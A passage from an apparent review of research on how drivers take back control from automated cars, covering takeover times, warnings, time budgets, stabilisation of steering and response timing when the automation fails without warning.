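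Practice also affects the overall average of 2.72 seconds. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same participants went through more than one condition, so many of the times came from people who had already taken over at least once that day. Drivers taking over for the first time probably take longer on average.

The one-second improvement is evidence that drivers benefit from a recent rehearsal, such as a takeover half an hour earlier. It does not establish that a single training session when someone buys a car would help a year later. However, Zhang and colleagues reasonably suggest that preparing and training drivers may achieve more than inventing new warnings.

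### Visual, sound and vibration warnings

A driver who is reading may miss a warning light on the dashboard, or notice it without realising that it is urgent. Drivers can hear a warning sound wherever they are looking, and can feel a vibrating seat even while watching and listening to a film. In a simulator experiment described in the Mineta Transportation Institute's *What Happens When Autonomous Vehicle Technology Fails?*, all participants received both a warning sound and a visual warning on the central console, but half reported not seeing the visual one.

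In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues collected, drivers responded 1.41 seconds faster with a sound or a vibration than with a visual warning alone, but each comparison uses five or fewer studies. The regression model, which uses all the studies, estimates a smaller benefit of about half a second for a sound. Adding a visual signal made no significant difference.

Yoon and colleagues (2019) tested all seven combinations of the three warning types, each with a phone conversation and with a video. Liang and colleagues give these mean takeover times, with standard deviations in brackets:

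| Warning | Phone conversation | Watching a video |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 2.56 s (1.10) | 2.42 s (1.09) |
| Vibration | 2.49 s (1.35) | 2.18 s (1.33) |
| Sound | 2.32 s (1.29) | 2.23 s (1.27) |
| Visual and vibration | 2.15 s (0.91) | 1.88 s (0.80) |
| Vibration and sound | 2.18 s (0.99) | 2.05 s (0.99) |
| Visual and sound | 2.11 s (1.08) | 1.97 s (0.95) |
| All three | 2.22 s (1.07) | 1.95 s (1.07) |

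Drivers responded most slowly to the visual warning alone, but it was only about 0.2 seconds slower than sound alone, a much smaller gap than the 1.41 seconds in the earlier comparison. The gap may depend on where the visual warning appears and whether the driver expects one. Combining two warnings made responses about 0.3 seconds faster on average than a single warning, and adding the third made them no faster.

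The standard deviations average about 1.24 seconds for single warnings and 0.95 seconds for pairs, so a second warning appears to make drivers more consistent as well as faster. A driver who misses one signal may catch the other. If so, a pair of warnings helps the slowest drivers more than the 0.3-second difference in the means suggests, and those drivers matter most for preventing crashes.

A better warning does not always shorten takeover time. Zhang and colleagues found that directional warnings, which indicate where the hazard is, did not shorten it, but note that they could still help drivers choose the right manoeuvre. Sekadakis's doctoral dissertation, *Safety Assessment and Behaviour Modelling of Take-Over Dynamics in Automated Driving*, compared a basic interface with one that combined visual, sound and touch cues. With the combined interface, drivers noticed the request sooner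 but took longer to take over, and they came close to a collision less often. They seem to have used the extra time to prepare.

### Mixed findings on age

Age had no clear effect on takeover time in either the direct comparisons or the regression model in Zhang and colleagues' collection, although one would expect older people to take over more slowly because their simple reactions are slower. Six experiments compared age groups directly, most of them with a gap of several decades, such as ages 20 and 70.

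Age correlated weakly with longer takeover times across experiments (0.22). This may reflect differences between the studies more than an effect of age, because older and younger people tended to take part in different kinds of experiments. Universities often test students in simple simulators, whereas companies with more realistic simulators tend to recruit middle-aged drivers.

Liang and colleagues tabulate two experiments that compared younger and older drivers, with different results. Körber and colleagues found no significant difference in response time in urgent situations, and the older drivers were about 0.15 seconds faster on average. Li and colleagues (2018) tested drivers who were reading and faced no urgent hazard. The younger drivers took 3.61 seconds on average, and the older drivers took 4.33 seconds.

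Urgency could explain the disagreement. Older drivers may respond as quickly as younger ones in an emergency but take longer when they have more time, though two experiments are not enough to establish this. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may compensate for slower reactions by driving more cautiously, taking over promptly even when they do not need to, and becoming less absorbed in other tasks. They call for research on drivers over 80, for whom these habits may no longer be enough.

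### A later meta-analysis with different results

Sekadakis and Yannis later combined 51 studies of takeovers at Levels 2 and 3. They linked shorter takeover times to harder braking and steering, according to NRSO, the road safety observatory at the National Technical University of Athens. This supports the warning that a fast response is not always a good one. Their estimates of what affects takeover time are harder to reconcile with earlier work.

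In Sekadakis's regression equation, an urgent takeover adds 2.32 seconds to takeover time, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that urgency shortens it. Each step up in traffic subtracts 0.68 seconds, although drivers in earlier experiments needed longer when there were other vehicles to consider. Each additional year of average age adds 0.034 seconds, or 1.7 seconds over 50 years, which would be a large effect.

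Some of these conflicts may come from differences in definitions. The equation has separate terms for urgency and the time budget, so the urgency term is the difference between urgent and non-urgent takeovers with the same budget. That difference may reflect how hard the situations were to deal with rather than how little time drivers had. Traffic volume describes how busy the road is, whereas Zhang and colleagues coded whether the driver had to take another vehicle into account. A busy road might keep drivers more attentive even if vehicles in the next lane make the decision harder.

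The largest effect is a reduction of 4.08 seconds from a term labelled "Driver Alert", but the term's meaning is unclear. Sekadakis describes it as how alert the driver is, while the published paper attributes the effect to takeover warnings. The ambiguity matters because the two causes call for different remedies.

The published paper gives the effects as percentages, such as a 64.7% reduction for alerts and a 36.7% increase for urgency. Dividing the effects in seconds by these percentages gives a reference time of about 6.3 seconds in both cases, more than twice Zhang and colleagues' average of 2.72 seconds. Neither the percentages nor the effects in seconds can therefore be applied to a typical takeover. Subtracting the 4.08-second reduction for alerts from 2.72 seconds, for example, would mean that the driver responds before the warning.

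Sekadakis presents the equation without confidence intervals, so readers cannot tell whether an estimate is precise or could easily be zero. Without those intervals and exact definitions, the 51-study results are not a good reason to abandon the earlier finding on urgency, which is supported by comparisons within experiments and a plausible mechanism.

### Why test drivers on public roads respond faster

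Almost all these figures come from simulators. The main evidence from real roads comes from California, where companies testing automated cars must report disengagements, the occasions when the car's automated mode is switched off. According to *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019), early annual reports had to include how long the driver took to take manual control. Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi (2019) analysed the data from 2014 to 2017.

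Liang and colleagues count 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers in that analysis. The manufacturers' mean response times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds, which is 1.58 seconds shorter than the average from experiments.

The two averages weight their data differently. The 1.14-second average must give more weight to manufacturers with more takeovers, because if the four manufacturers counted equally, the average would be at least 1.40 seconds (three at 0.83 and one at 3.10). It therefore mainly reflects a few companies with many reports and fast drivers. In the other average, Zhang and colleagues gave a group of 10 people as much weight as a group of 100.

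Training and attention probably explain much of the remaining difference. American test vehicles such as Waymo's carry a trained safety driver whose job is to watch for problems (de Winter et al., 2021), so the closest match in the experiments is an attentive Level 2 driver. If that driver hears a warning, faces an urgent hazard and has no visual task, Zhang and colleagues' model predicts a response time of about 1.5 seconds, or 1.8 seconds if the driver must also consider other road users. That accounts for most of the gap before allowing for practice. But if many of the California disengagements were not urgent, the model would predict at least 2.3 seconds, and attention would explain less of the gap.

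Test drivers also get practice, but some get much more than others. Consumer Watchdog's *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*, an analysis by a campaign group, cites reports of 124 failures in 635,868 miles for Waymo (about one every 5,100 miles) and 178 in 3,125 miles for Delphi (about one every 18 miles). A driver who expects to intervene several times in a day of testing is unlikely to be surprised by a failure.

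The reporting rules could also shorten the reported times. According to Consumer Watchdog, California counts a disengagement when the technology fails or when safety requires the driver to switch it off. In the second case, the driver has already noticed the problem and decided to act. If a manufacturer starts timing only when the driver begins to intervene, the result leaves out most of what a takeover experiment measures. Manufacturers also timed their own drivers, and differences in their methods may explain part of the range from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

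How researchers define taking control could matter just as much. A safety driver may keep their hands close to the wheel and switch the automation off with a touch. Zhang and colleagues included only experiments in which drivers had their hands off the wheel, and many of those researchers counted a takeover only when the driver deliberately turned the wheel or pressed the brake. In the previous section's worked example, the driver turned the wheel 1.8 seconds after grasping it, which is more than the difference between the road tests and the experiments.

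Realism is a weaker explanation. Takeover times in Zhang and colleagues' collection did not depend significantly on how realistic the simulator was, although drivers may respond faster when the danger is real. The most realistic group, moving simulators and real cars, averaged 2.57 seconds, against 2.67 for the simplest simulators. Only five of those studies used real cars, so a difference between simulators and roads could still exist.

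The California data cannot show how much each of these causes contributes. To find out, researchers would have to test trained and untrained drivers both on the road and in a simulator, with the same warning and the same definition of an intervention. Until they do, 1.14 seconds is at best an estimate for attentive professionals who expect trouble, and a carmaker cannot assume it holds for an owner who is reading behind the wheel.

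## Regaining understanding and stable control

Takeover time ends when the driver first steers or brakes deliberately, but the driver may still not know whether the next lane is free. A complete takeover has five parts: the driver gets their hands and feet to the controls (motor readiness), works out what the nearby traffic is doing (situation awareness), chooses a manoeuvre, carries it out, and brings the car back to a steady course (stabilisation). These parts overlap but take very different amounts of time. The hands usually reach the wheel within about two seconds, while steering can remain unsteady for half a minute.

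### Why the hands are ready first

Once a driver knows that the tone means "take over", they can grasp the wheel by habit because it is always in the same place. Understanding the traffic takes longer because it is different every time. The driver has to look ahead, in the mirrors and at the next lane, and a single brief glance shows where a car is but not how fast it is moving.

*The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*, by Jarosch, Gold and colleagues, reviews experiments on these separate steps. In one by Marberger, drivers who had been playing Tetris on a fixed tablet looked at the road about 2 seconds later than drivers who had been listening to an audiobook, but they did not touch the wheel or switch off the automation significantly later. The Tetris players therefore took control after a much shorter look at the road, a difference that takeover time alone would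 not show.

A driver's posture or occupied hands can delay a takeover. Marberger also had drivers search for an object in a bag on the back seat, and they needed 5.1 seconds on average to take over, compared with 3 to 3.6 seconds for drivers who had not turned round. In another experiment, drivers with their hands inside a bag took about 0.7 seconds longer to respond when they had to change lanes, but not when they had to stop, presumably because braking does not require a free hand.

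Across these experiments, Jarosch and colleagues found that visual tasks affected the quality of the driver's intervention more than its timing. The results for mentally demanding tasks were mixed. Such a task can use up the attention a driver needs to understand the traffic, but it can also keep a bored driver alert.

### How researchers measure each part

| Part of the takeover | Common measures | What they can miss |
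|---|---|---|
| Motor readiness | Time until the hands hold the wheel or the driver presses a button for manual control | Whether the driver has looked at the road |
| Situation awareness | Where the driver looks, questions about the scene, drivers' own ratings | Drivers can look at a car without noticing it, or overrate what they know |
| Choice of manoeuvre | Mirror checks, whether the driver brakes or steers, crashes | A driver may swerve into an unchecked lane that happens to be empty |
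| Carrying out the manoeuvre | Minimum time to collision, peak acceleration | Whether the driver felt in control |
| Stabilisation | Variation in lane position, steering and speed | Some steering is part of the manoeuvre, not a sign of poor control |

Time to collision is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. Researchers take the lowest value during the manoeuvre. If a driver travelling at a constant 108 km/h leaves the lane 45 metres before a stationary lorry, the minimum is 1.5 seconds.

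A higher minimum time to collision means that the car stayed further from a collision with the lorry, but not necessarily that the takeover was better. Liang and colleagues cite Radlmayr and colleagues (2018), who object that drivers often achieve a high minimum by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable and could cause the car behind to run into them. Researchers therefore need to report peak deceleration and peak sideways acceleration as well, because these show how violent the manoeuvre was.

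In a 2026 review, Liang and colleagues count 38 indicators of how well a takeover went and find no accepted standard for choosing among them. Two research teams could therefore assess the same drivers and disagree about which of them took over well.

### How long it takes to rebuild a traffic scene

The most direct test of situation awareness is to ask people to reconstruct what they have just seen. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 people animated clips of traffic on a three-lane road from the driver's viewpoint. The clips were 1 to 20 seconds long. After each one, participants placed the cars on a view of the road from above and indicated how fast each was going relative to their own car.

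Participants placed the cars more accurately after longer clips, but the improvement levelled off between 7 and 12 seconds. Their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds. This order makes sense because a person has to know where a car is before they can watch how it moves.

These figures are not minimum time budgets, because a driver avoiding a lorry needs to know only whether there is a gap in the next lane and whether anyone is about to fill it, not the position of every car. On the other hand, the participants had nothing to do except watch, and knew that questions would follow. A driver who is also putting down a phone and finding the pedals probably learns less in the same time.

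Drivers may benefit from even more notice before a routine handover. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) cites a web-based study by Tan and Zhang (2022) in which drivers leaving a motorway had the best situation awareness when the request came 16 to 30 seconds ahead. A car cannot give that much notice of a hazard, such as a lorry, that its sensors detect only 8 seconds away.

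### Five seconds or seven

Many of the time budgets that researchers use today are based on an experiment by Gold, Damböck and colleagues in *Take over!* (2013). It tested how early a car has to call back a driver who is not paying attention. Participants used a tablet while a moving simulator drove itself, then received a takeover request 5 or 7 seconds before the system's limit. Gold and colleagues compared both conditions with manual driving.

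The simulated car was travelling at 120 km/h. According to Liang and colleagues, drivers took an average of 2.10 seconds to take over with the 5-second budget and 2.89 seconds with the 7-second budget. Gold and colleagues concluded that drivers with less time decided and reacted faster, but generally less well.

Gold and Bengler (2014) give times for the earlier steps with the same two time budgets. Drivers with 5 seconds first looked at the road after 0.7 seconds and touched the wheel after 1.5 seconds. Drivers with 7 seconds took 0.9 and 1.8 seconds. If these times also apply to the 2013 drivers, those with 5 seconds waited about 0.6 seconds between touching the wheel and using it, and those with 7 seconds waited about 1.1 seconds. Most of the extra response time with the longer budget would then come after drivers touched the wheel, when they can check the traffic and decide what to do.

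Later experiments with distracted drivers often used 7 seconds, although Gold and colleagues did not show that it was enough. Liang and colleagues note that drivers in the 2013 experiment had low situation awareness even with 7 seconds, and list that experiment's recommended time as 7 seconds or more.

### Why a later response can be safer

The review by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), mentioned in the previous section, shows the same pattern over a wider range of budgets. Drivers with longer budgets respond later but still have more time left for the manoeuvre. How much this helps depends on how sharply they have to steer. A car that moves sideways by a distance d in time t, and finishes with no sideways speed, needs a sideways acceleration of at least:

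> a = 4d ÷ t²

The formula assumes that the car accelerates towards the next lane for the first half of the time and slows its sideways movement for the second half. The table applies the formula to a lane 3.5 metres wide and assumes that the driver must finish the lane change by the end of the time budget.

| Source | Time budget | Mean takeover time | Time left | Minimum sideways acceleration |
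|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eriksson and Stanton | 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s | 4.0 m/s² |
| Eriksson and Stanton | 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s | 3.7 m/s² |
| Eriksson and Stanton | 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s | 1.3 m/s² |
| Eriksson and Stanton | 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s | 0.9 m/s² |
| Gold and colleagues | 5 s | 2.10 s | 2.90 s | 1.7 m/s² |
| Gold and colleagues | 7 s | 2.89 s | 4.11 s | 0.8 m/s² |

Drivers in the review who had 7 seconds to avoid a hazard responded 1.9 seconds later than those who had 3, but needed less than a quarter of the sideways acceleration. Having 4 seconds instead of 3 made almost no difference because drivers took nearly a second longer to respond. These accelerations are minimums that assume drivers can reverse the steering instantly, so real drivers need more. The comparisons are between different experiments, so the drivers and hazards also differed.

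Drivers respond later still when there is no time pressure. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* (Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues) reports from the same review that median times were 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than under time pressure, depending on what the driver was doing.

Short time budgets also make steering more erratic. Li, Xuan and Li (2023), in *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior*, asked 40 drivers to steer round a vehicle blocking part of a simulated motorway, with a time budget of 3 or 5 seconds and in light or heavy traffic. In light traffic, the average steering reversal rate (how often the driver reversed the direction of steering) was 8.9 with 5 seconds and 13.8 with 3 seconds. Drivers reacted sooner in more urgent situations but took longer overall to avoid the vehicle, return to their lane and switch the automation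 back on.

This experiment probably understates the danger of a 3-second budget. When a driver crashed, Li and colleagues ended the run and deleted its data, so their averages include only the drivers who avoided the obstacle. The participants were also all between 22 and 37 years old.

Control can get worse while response time stays the same. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Lin in which time budgets of 3, 4 and 5 seconds made no difference to reaction time, but drivers accelerated, braked or steered significantly harder with 3 or 4 seconds than with 5.

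A later response is safer only if the driver is given more time. When the available time is fixed, each second spent responding leaves one second less for the manoeuvre.

### How long control stays unsteady

The effects of a takeover continue after the driver avoids the obstacle. Gruden and colleagues analysed 704 takeovers from two simulator experiments, with 30 and 28 drivers. The drivers played a puzzle game on a phone while the car drove through a town, then took over to deal with pedestrian crossings, a complicated junction, a school area and parking. A tone sounded 5 seconds before automated driving became unavailable.

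Gruden and colleagues averaged each measure over short periods that began every 2 seconds from the moment of takeover. They called a measure stable once its average no longer differed significantly from that of any later period. Drivers' gaze became stable after about 2 seconds, their pupil size (a sign of mental effort) after 6, their steering after 8 and their speed after 8 to 10. Their skin conductance, which rises with stress, was still not stable by the end of the analysis.

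A driver can therefore look steadily at the road while steering unsteadily. But the last period that Gruden and colleagues analysed began 12 seconds after the takeover, so they could not detect steering that took half a minute to settle. Some of the steering was also necessary, for example to change lanes at the junction.

Researchers who observed drivers for longer have found that control stabilises later. In a simulator experiment by Merat and colleagues (2014), *Transition to manual*, drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane. The automation switched off at regular intervals in some drives, and in others when the driver had looked away from the road for too long. Drivers took a similar time to stabilise in both cases, but they steered more steadily when they could predict the change.

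Gruden and colleagues also cite three experiments by Kim et al. in which drivers said "stable" once they felt fully in control. This took 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds on average. Drivers presumably feel stable only after the car has been steady for a while, so self-reports should give longer times. The slowest recoveries were in an experiment by Zhang et al., in which about a quarter of drivers spent more than 10 seconds of every minute outside their lane for over five minutes after taking over.

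These results show that a driver who has just taken over is still driving worse than usual when the first hazard has passed. They do not give a single stabilisation time, because the researchers measured different things on different roads.

Gruden and colleagues argue that a time budget should be at least about as long as the driver's reaction and stabilisation times combined. Adding their stabilisation time of 8 to 10 seconds to the pooled average takeover time of 2.72 seconds gives 11 to 13 seconds, about twice the 6 seconds they found typical in experiments. This is a sensible target for routine handovers, but it is more than a driver needs to avoid one obstacle, such as a lorry, because the driver can pass it safely while still steering a little unevenly. The longer target matters when a second hazard may follow, such as a queue of traffic just beyond the lorry.

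### Can a driver have too much time?

Liang and colleagues propose that outcomes follow an upside-down U as the time budget grows. With very little time, drivers overreact or crash. With more time, outcomes improve to a peak, then gradually decline because drivers wait, lose interest or mistake the request for a false alarm. The proposal is qualitative, and they have not fitted a curve to data.

The experiments described above give good support for the rising side of the curve, but there is much less evidence for a decline. Liang and colleagues tabulate nine experiments that compared two or more budgets. In six of them, the recommended budget was the longest one tested, so those six cannot show a peak.

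The other three studies are consistent with a levelling off. Mok and colleagues (2015) tested 2, 5 and 8 seconds and suggested 5. Shahini and colleagues (2023) tested 5, 8 and 10 seconds and suggested at least 8. Wan and Wu (2018) tested six budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and considered 10 seconds an acceptable compromise between safety and efficiency. According to Liang and colleagues, Wan and Wu found that very long budgets brought no significant further gain in safety, not that they made drivers less safe.

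Drivers' opinions provide some evidence of a decline. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, cite an experiment in which drivers received two warnings. Drivers were most satisfied when the warnings were 7 seconds apart, while a 9-second gap led them to pay more attention to their non-driving task. However, in a study by Yin and Pan (2020), older people preferred a 45-second time budget to a 15-second one.

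Whether the curve has a peak also depends on how researchers define a good outcome. Liang and colleagues include comfort and efficiency as well as safety, and suggest combining them in one score. A score that gives more weight to efficiency will start to fall at a shorter time budget, even if drivers behave the same way. For safety alone, the evidence supports a curve that rises and then flattens, so a designer who can warn drivers 12 seconds before a hazard has no good experimental reason to wait until 7 seconds before it.

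### Budgets that adapt to the driver

No fixed budget suits both a driver watching an empty road and one typing an email in heavy traffic. Liang and colleagues propose that the car should set the budget separately for each takeover:

> time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time the driver has left for the manoeuvre after the first deliberate input. Researchers usually calculate it after an experiment by subtracting the driver's takeover time from the time budget. In an adaptive system, the designer would have to choose it beforehand. It also has to be long enough to cover errors in the predicted takeover time, because a driver who takes a second longer than predicted has a second less for the manoeuvre.

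To estimate a suitable buffer, Liang and colleagues subtracted typical takeover times from the time budgets that researchers had recommended in ten experiments. The average buffer was 6.00 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Excluding one experiment with a recommended budget of 15 seconds lowers the average buffer to 5.3 seconds. Since many researchers recommended the longest budget they had tried, the estimate partly reflects which budgets they chose to test.

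The simulator study by Liang, Calvert and van Lint examines the buffer in more detail. Each of the 57 drivers took over nine times on a two-lane motorway at 100 km/h, with a crash blocking the lane 7 seconds ahead. The nine scenarios combined three traffic densities (0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre) with three versions of a memory task, in which drivers had to remember earlier positions of a blue box. Each time, drivers had to pull into the left lane, pass the crash and return. They then rated the risk and their own performance, and said how much more or less time they would have liked.

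All drivers avoided the crash. In heavier traffic, they braked harder, made larger steering movements, had shorter minimum times to collision and felt less safe. Drivers with buffers of 5 to 6 seconds were the most satisfied, felt almost no risk and braked more gently than those with shorter buffers. Liang and colleagues conclude that 5 to 6 seconds may be the best range and that longer buffers would add little.

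The experiment does not show that a longer buffer makes driving smoother, because Liang and colleagues did not assign the buffers. Every driver had a budget of 7 seconds, so a driver who took over in 2 seconds had a buffer of 5 seconds. Drivers with longer buffers may have driven more smoothly because they were more skilled or because the road was empty. No buffer could be longer than 7 seconds, so the experiment could not test whether more time would help, though drivers generally wanted more.

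Liang and colleagues used the drivers' preferences to derive a rule for setting the time budget. The rule adds 6.35 seconds to a predicted takeover time of up to 3 seconds, and 5.30 seconds to a longer one. A driver predicted to need 2 seconds would get a budget of 8.35 seconds, and one predicted to need 5 seconds would get 10.30 seconds.

But the rule has an awkward jump in the middle. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 3 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, while a slightly slower driver, at 3.1 seconds, gets only 8.40. Anyone with a prediction between 3 and 4.05 seconds would get less time than a driver who needs exactly 3. The same paper contains a simpler formula without this problem:

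> preferred time budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 seconds

Liang and colleagues report that their two-part rule matched drivers' preferred time budgets with an average error 13% lower than that of a fixed 7-second budget. This test is weak because they derived the rule from the same drivers' preferences. Most of those drivers also wanted more than 7 seconds, so a fixed budget of 8 or 9 seconds might also have reduced the error. No driver experienced an adaptive budget, and every takeover required the same manoeuvre.

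An adaptive budget also depends on detecting the hazard early. At 100 km/h, the car must sound the tone 194 metres before the obstacle to give the driver 7 seconds, and 286 metres before it to give 10.3 seconds. If the sensors first identify the obstacle at 200 metres, the car cannot provide the longer budget, even if it predicts that the driver will be slow. Liang and colleagues therefore intend their method mainly for situations that are not time-critical.

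### Alertness, spare capacity and predicting a takeover

To set an adaptive budget, the car must predict the driver's takeover time before it sounds the tone. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) investigated what this prediction requires in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*. They appear to have used the same experiment, with 57 drivers and nine takeovers each. They excluded early takeovers and those with incomplete questionnaires or equipment faults, which left 466 of the 513 takeovers.

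Researchers measured situation awareness through eye tracking and drivers' own ratings, including how alert they had felt before the takeover request. They also measured spare capacity, which is a driver's ability to handle a task minus the task's demands. A skilled driver has more spare capacity on an empty road than in dense traffic.

Liang, Kästle and colleagues first predicted each outcome from drivers' characteristics, such as age, experience and driving style, using a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. They then measured how much the average error fell when they added situation awareness or spare capacity as a predictor. Asterisks mark changes that were not statistically significant.

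| Outcome | Error reduction from adding situation awareness | Error reduction from adding spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Time to press the manual-control button | 9.9% | 3.2%* |
| Time to look at the road | 12.8% | none* |
| Takeover time | 5.5% | 10.6% |
| Largest steering angle | 3.9%* | 18.3% |
| Hardest braking | 2.9%* | 15.8% |
| Minimum time to collision | none* | 2.4%* |

Situation awareness helped to predict how soon drivers looked up and pressed the button, but spare capacity was a better predictor of how they then drove. This fits the earlier distinction between motor readiness and control, since an alert driver reaches the controls quickly but may still be overloaded.

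However, drivers rated their capacity only after each takeover. A driver who has just braked hard may decide that the task was difficult, so the braking may have caused the low rating rather than the reverse. Liang, Kästle and colleagues also did not ask drivers to reconstruct the traffic, so their results do not show that knowing where the other cars are matters little for a safe manoeuvre.

The timing of the ratings is an even bigger problem for an adaptive time budget, because drivers give them after the takeover, too late for the car to use. Predictions of takeover time based only on drivers' characteristics were off by 1.0 second on average. Adding both situation awareness and spare capacity reduced the average error only to 0.9 seconds.

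Some errors were much larger than the average. The root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large errors, was 1.31 seconds for the predictions from characteristics alone. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, one takeover in 20 will be at least 2.2 seconds slower than predicted, which would cut a planned buffer of 5.30 seconds to about 3 seconds or less. Because takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, the slowest drivers would probably have even less time left.

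## Intervening when no usable warning comes

A car can give its driver a longer time budget only if it detects that it is about to reach a limit. In a silent failure the driver gets no warning, and some warnings come too late to help.

At Level 2, watching for silent failures is the driver's normal job. The car steers and brakes correctly nearly all the time, and the driver has to spot the rare occasions when it does not. In an ordinary car, a driver who sees a stationary lorry ahead knows that they have to brake. A Level 2 driver also has to predict whether the car will brake, because a car that has missed the lorry behaves just like one that has detected it until the moment when braking would normally begin.

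### How much time is left once the car should have braked

Suppose a Level 2 car is approaching the lorry at 108 km/h and usually slows for obstacles at 3.5 m/s². The lead time for braking to a halt is the speed divided by twice the deceleration, so the car should start braking about 4.3 seconds before the expected impact. The driver can brake harder, at perhaps 7 m/s² on a dry road, and has to start 2.1 seconds before impact. The time between these two moments is:

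> (speed ÷ 2) × (1 ÷ normal deceleration − 1 ÷ emergency deceleration) = 15 × (1 ÷ 3.5 − 1 ÷ 7) ≈ 2.1 seconds

In those 2.1 seconds the driver has to notice that the car is not slowing, decide that it won't, and brake. If the car normally brakes later and harder, at 5 m/s², the driver has only 0.9 seconds. Both cars stop safely when they work, but the one that brakes early and gently gives its driver more time to discover a failure.

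The driver could avoid the problem by always braking before the car does, but if the car misses one obstacle in 1,000, 999 of every 1,000 brakings would be unnecessary and the driver would get little benefit from the automation. Waiting for the car to brake works those 999 times, and each success makes waiting seem safer.

### Why reaction time is hard to define in real traffic

Researchers who study braking often start timing when the brake lights of the vehicle ahead come on. A widely used review by Green (2000) gave typical reaction times of 0.70 to 0.75 seconds for events that drivers expect, 1.25 seconds for common but unexpected signals such as brake lights, and 1.5 seconds for surprises such as something suddenly entering the road.

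Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016), in *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, argue that such figures describe real emergencies badly. They analysed recordings of 116 rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes involving cars, lorries and buses. In 59% of the events in which they could compare braking with the approaching danger, the brake lights of the vehicle ahead were on the whole time, so there was no moment from which to measure a reaction time.

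They used visual looming instead, which is the way an object appears to grow as it gets closer. Their measure, inverse tau, compares how fast the image of the vehicle ahead is widening with how wide it already is:

> inverse tau = rate at which the image widens ÷ current width of the image ≈ 1 ÷ time to collision

A value of 0.2 per second means that a collision is about 5 seconds away at the current closing speed. A driver closing on a vehicle at 108 km/h reaches this value 150 metres away, and one closing at 36 km/h reaches it at 50 metres.

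Looming predicted braking well. In 142 events, the driver looked back at the road after looming had passed 0.2. All but one of these drivers started braking within a second, with an average of 0.42 seconds. In another 122 events, the driver was already looking ahead when looming reached 0.2. Of these drivers, 80 braked within the next second, 20 had braked earlier and 22 took longer.

Drivers therefore responded quickly once the danger was visually obvious, and faster when it was more urgent. Timing the same drivers from the first brake light could give response times of several seconds and make them seem slow.

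The 0.2 threshold is probably too high for drivers in general. The recordings include only crashes and near-crashes, so they leave out anyone who noticed the problem early and braked gently. They also come mainly from ordinary driving, where drivers know that braking is their job. Of the 323 drivers whose events met the criteria for analysis, only ten did not try to avoid the collision.

### Starting the clock at the first surprise

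Looming works for rear-end conflicts but not for every kind of conflict. Suppose a car on a side road should give way at a junction but approaches at a steady speed and drives straight out. The driver on the main road could see the car all along, and its movement never changed. The car became dangerous when it was too close to the junction to stop comfortably.

Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, propose measuring response time from the first evidence that contradicts what the driver expects. Brake lights ahead are surprising on an empty motorway but not at a red traffic light. At the junction, the first surprise comes when the other car can no longer brake comfortably to a stop.

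The researchers, who work at the self-driving car company Waymo, tested the idea on 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes with alert drivers who were looking at the road. For each event, two people marked the first surprising evidence and the point at which the danger was clear, which they defined by a fixed level of looming. The time between the two is the ramp-up time. The best-fitting line was:

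> response time = 0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time (in seconds)

The predicted response time is 0.63 seconds if the danger becomes clear at once and 1.57 seconds if it takes 2 seconds to become clear. The correlation between this ramp-up time and response time was 0.55, so ramp-up time accounts for only about 30% of the variation in response time between events.

The equation also did fairly well on four simulator experiments that the researchers had not used to create it:

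| Ramp-up time | Predicted mean response time | Observed mean response time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 s | 0.94 s | 1.04 s |
| 2.6 s | 1.87 s | 2.18 s |
| 2.9 s | 2.02 s | 1.82 s |
| 3.6 s | 2.36 s | 3.16 s |

The observed averages differ by a factor of three, which is strong evidence against using one reaction time for every emergency. The prediction is least accurate for the slowest-developing event, the one for which a designer would most need to know how long a driver might take.

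The method has two weaknesses. It relies on people to judge what a driver would have found surprising. The researchers also excluded five events in which the driver did not respond at all, so the equation estimates how soon drivers respond when they do, but not how often they fail to respond.

A computer model could replace some of the human judgement. Engström and colleagues demonstrate one that predicts where nearby vehicles will be a second later. It calculates surprise as the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened, so an event with a predicted probability of 50% scores 0.7 and one with a probability of 1% scores 4.6. A simulated driver acts when enough surprise has built up. Lowering this threshold makes responses faster but causes more false alarms. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) suggests using such scores in developing automated cars and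 inside the cars, to measure how predictable other road users are.

For a Level 2 driver, the most important expectation is about their own car. A driver who expects the car to stop for a lorry in the lane is not surprised by the lorry. The first surprise comes when the car does not slow down, 4.3 seconds before impact in the earlier example. Applied to this case, the equation predicts that the average driver would brake in time only if the failure became clear within about 3.2 seconds. Engström and colleagues did not test their equation on drivers supervising automation, who may well need longer to abandon their expectation.

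### Drivers who crashed while looking at the obstacle

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested what happens when a very reliable car fails to react to something in its path. The 106 participants were Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving. Each sat behind the wheel while the car followed another round a Swedish test track at about 70 km/h. The automation steered and kept its distance almost perfectly for 30 minutes.

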